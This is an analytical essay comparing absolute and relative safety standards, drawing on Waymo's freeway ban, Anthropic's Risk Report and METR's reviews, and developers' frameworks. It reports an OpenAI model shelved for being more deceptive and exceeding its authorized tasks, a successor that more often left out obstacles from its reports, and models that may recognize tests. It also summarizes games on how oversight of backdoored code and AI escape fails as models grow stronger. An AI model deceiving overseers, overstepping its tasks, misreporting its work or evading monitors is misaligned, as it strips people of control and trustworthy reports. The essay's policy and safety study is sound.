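Human drivers, the alternative to driverless cars, have been measured better than any alternative in AI research. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the cars only have to be safer than human drivers, that looks like an overwhelming case for letting them drive.

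California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026. The ban came after three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective action. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second such halt of the year.

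The department appears to have applied a nearly absolute standard, under which a car that repeatedly drives into work zones is unacceptable no matter how few people its fleet injures. But a careful relative comparison might have led to the same decision. An average over all of Waymo's miles doesn't show how its cars perform on freeways, let alone around freeway construction. The relevant figure is how many closed work zones human drivers enter for every thousand they pass, and none of these reports gives it.

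Software errors can also be more closely linked than human ones. If one car misreads a row of cones, others running the same software may misread it too, and three of them entered the same closure. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on average and still be more likely to injure many people in one night.

A regulator applying an absolute standard can overlook how passengers will travel once the cars are banned. If the 82% figure applied on freeways, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a distance in which Waymo's cars had 18. Moving passengers into human-driven cars would then cause injuries that nobody would blame on the department. But the state left the cars on city streets, so some passengers could take a slower driverless trip instead. Withdrawing a system only from the setting where it has failed loses much less of its benefit than withdrawing it everywhere.

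### Probably low risk, on inadequate evidence

Regulators can at least count crashes, but to judge the danger that an AI system will act against its developer's intentions, they have mainly the developer's own arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely, partly because the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and because severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

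Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities, and much less by Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

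These conclusions are compatible because one is about the level of risk and the other is about the evidence. Someone may correctly guess that a bridge will hold without having seen any calculation that shows it. An absolute standard therefore has to specify both how low the risk must be and how strong the proof must be. Anthropic's models passed if the standard requires only a best guess that the risk is low, but failed if the developer must demonstrate it.

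Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

Reassurance based on limited capabilities also stops being valid as models improve. In a 2025 review, METR relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* again judged the catastrophic risk low, this time from models that might speed up AI research. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so people can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold even when the threshold was written down in advance.

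None of this shows that another developer does better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Knowing which company is best helps a customer choose a supplier, but a government deciding whether to let any of them continue needs to know whether the best one is good enough.

### Rules that count only added risk

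Some developers have written a relative standard into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a severe danger closely only if, among other conditions, it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the harm without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. The policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 based its most serious threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

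There is a good argument for such rules. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous instructions, withholding an equally capable one protects nobody and deprives people of its legitimate uses. A careful developer that withholds its model may also lose customers and influence to a careless one.

The objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented uplift example, the new model brought a 1.2-fold uplift over the AI tools everyone already had. Seven releases, each with a 1.2-fold uplift over the one before, would raise novices' success rate from 5% to about 18% (5% × 1.2⁷). A rule that permits any uplift below 1.5-fold would approve every one of them, although together they would make novices 3.6 times as likely to succeed.

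The objection applies differently to OpenAI's two provisions. The first has a fixed baseline of tools from 2021, so the whole 3.6-fold increase would count. The provision about competitors has a moving baseline, and the requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully doesn't solve the problem if each developer judges only its own small change. Two developers could each keep relaxing their safeguards in response to the other without either ever making a large change.

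A fixed baseline has a drawback too. A developer that enters the market late may find that others have used up the entire permitted increase in risk, so its own restraint would achieve little. One solution is to limit the total risk from all developers' releases since some fixed date. No single company can enforce such a limit, so it would have to come from a government or an agreement among developers.

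Companies can also change their own absolute limits. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An update may well correct a poorly defined threshold, but outsiders need to see the old and new thresholds applied to the same model to know whether the standard has become easier to meet.

The same report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An argument from such benefits is relative, because how much good the company does by staying at the frontier depends on who would otherwise be there.

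### A lead over the alternatives can disappear

Even an accurate comparison applies only to the systems tested. In the debate experiments, simply trusting the adviser beat several oversight methods because today's models are mostly truthful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If a later model deceived its users, trusting it would go from the most accurate option to the least accurate, and debate might go from worse than the alternative to better.

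A growing difference in ability between the overseer and the AI system could have the opposite effect, turning a useful method into a useless one. Engels and colleagues studied this with games between a Guard, a model that tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, a model that tries to defeat it:

1. Models of varying ability played both roles against one another.
2. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini. Elo is the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven.
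3. They compared these ratings with each model's general Elo, which comes from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.
4. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the AI system is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer.

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so five checks that each succeed 95% of the time give only a 77% chance of overall success. The table shows the estimates with the best number of checks for each game.

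| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, judging the debate is hardly better than tossing a coin, which would be right 50% of the time, even though debate looks by far the best of the methods. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

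These figures are rough. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data, and the games are far simpler than real oversight. The models were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be, and playing an AI system that escapes in a story is very different from escaping. The exact values therefore matter less than the finding that greater ability helped the two sides by different amounts in different games. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced a flaw that worked at all.

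Someone choosing between two methods should therefore ask how quickly each one gets worse. Suppose one monitor catches 80% of bad actions today but loses 10 percentage points with each new generation of models, while another catches 70% and loses 2. The first is still ahead after one generation, at 70% to 68%, but behind after two, at 60% to 66%. A company that adopts the first because it is ahead today needs to schedule a new comparison before the second new generation arrives.

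### Waiting as one of the alternatives

A company can also decline to deploy a system, or wait. Unlike an oracle, these options really exist, so a list of alternatives is incomplete without them.

Let B be the benefit of deploying a system over some period, p the chance of a disaster with the best oversight method in place, D the damage from a disaster, and W the value of waiting. Deployment is the better choice only if

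B − pD > W.

Suppose that deploying brings a benefit of $8 million, a disaster would cost $1 billion, and waiting itself brings no gain or loss. Three oversight methods leave disaster risks of 3%, 2% and 1%. The third is the best, but its expected damage is $10 million, so deploying with it loses $2 million on average. If six months of further work would reduce the risk to 0.5%, the company could deploy then with an expected gain of $3 million. Someone who judges methods only against the alternatives can therefore reject all three without demanding perfection, as long as waiting counts as an alternative.

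OpenAI made a choice of this kind in September 2026, when it dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

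Jain's explanation relies on an absolute standard, but the decision also makes sense as a comparison. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and a successor was due within weeks, so the company gave up only the improvement from one version to the next, and only until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company could rarely lose less by waiting, so the case is weak evidence of what one would do if holding back meant losing a year or having no product to sell.

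It also does not show how much the delay improved safety. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. These results compare it with GPT-6 Astra, and measuring the effect of the delay would require running the same tests on the shelved model.

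Waiting also carries risk. A company can keep a model from the public and still use it internally, with access to the company's code and computers. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment the report examines. If so, shelving a release leaves most of that risk in place. Slowing training or restricting internal use would address it more directly. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

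The value of waiting also depends on what other developers do. If a rival releases a similar model the next day, one company's delay protects few people. Every developer can make this argument about the others, so all of them may go ahead even though each would have preferred that everyone wait. An agreement or law that binds them all makes waiting more valuable. Collman worries that promising oversight methods make such an agreement less likely, whereas Shah doubts that they have much influence on it.

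Counting waiting as one of the alternatives settles part of the argument between the two standards. Anyone who rejects the best available oversight method has to say what will happen in the meantime, including what people will use instead, and anyone who favours adopting it has to show that it beats waiting as well as the other methods. They can still disagree about how to value an irreversible disaster, since multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any decision.

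People can also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Given METR's findings, someone who goes by the best guess would let Anthropic continue, while someone who wants the developer to demonstrate safety would tell it to wait. Waymo can address the same disagreement by driving more miles under restrictions and publishing the results. AI developers can collect evidence about minor failures in a similar way, but they can't estimate the rate of irreversible loss of control by waiting to observe several cases.
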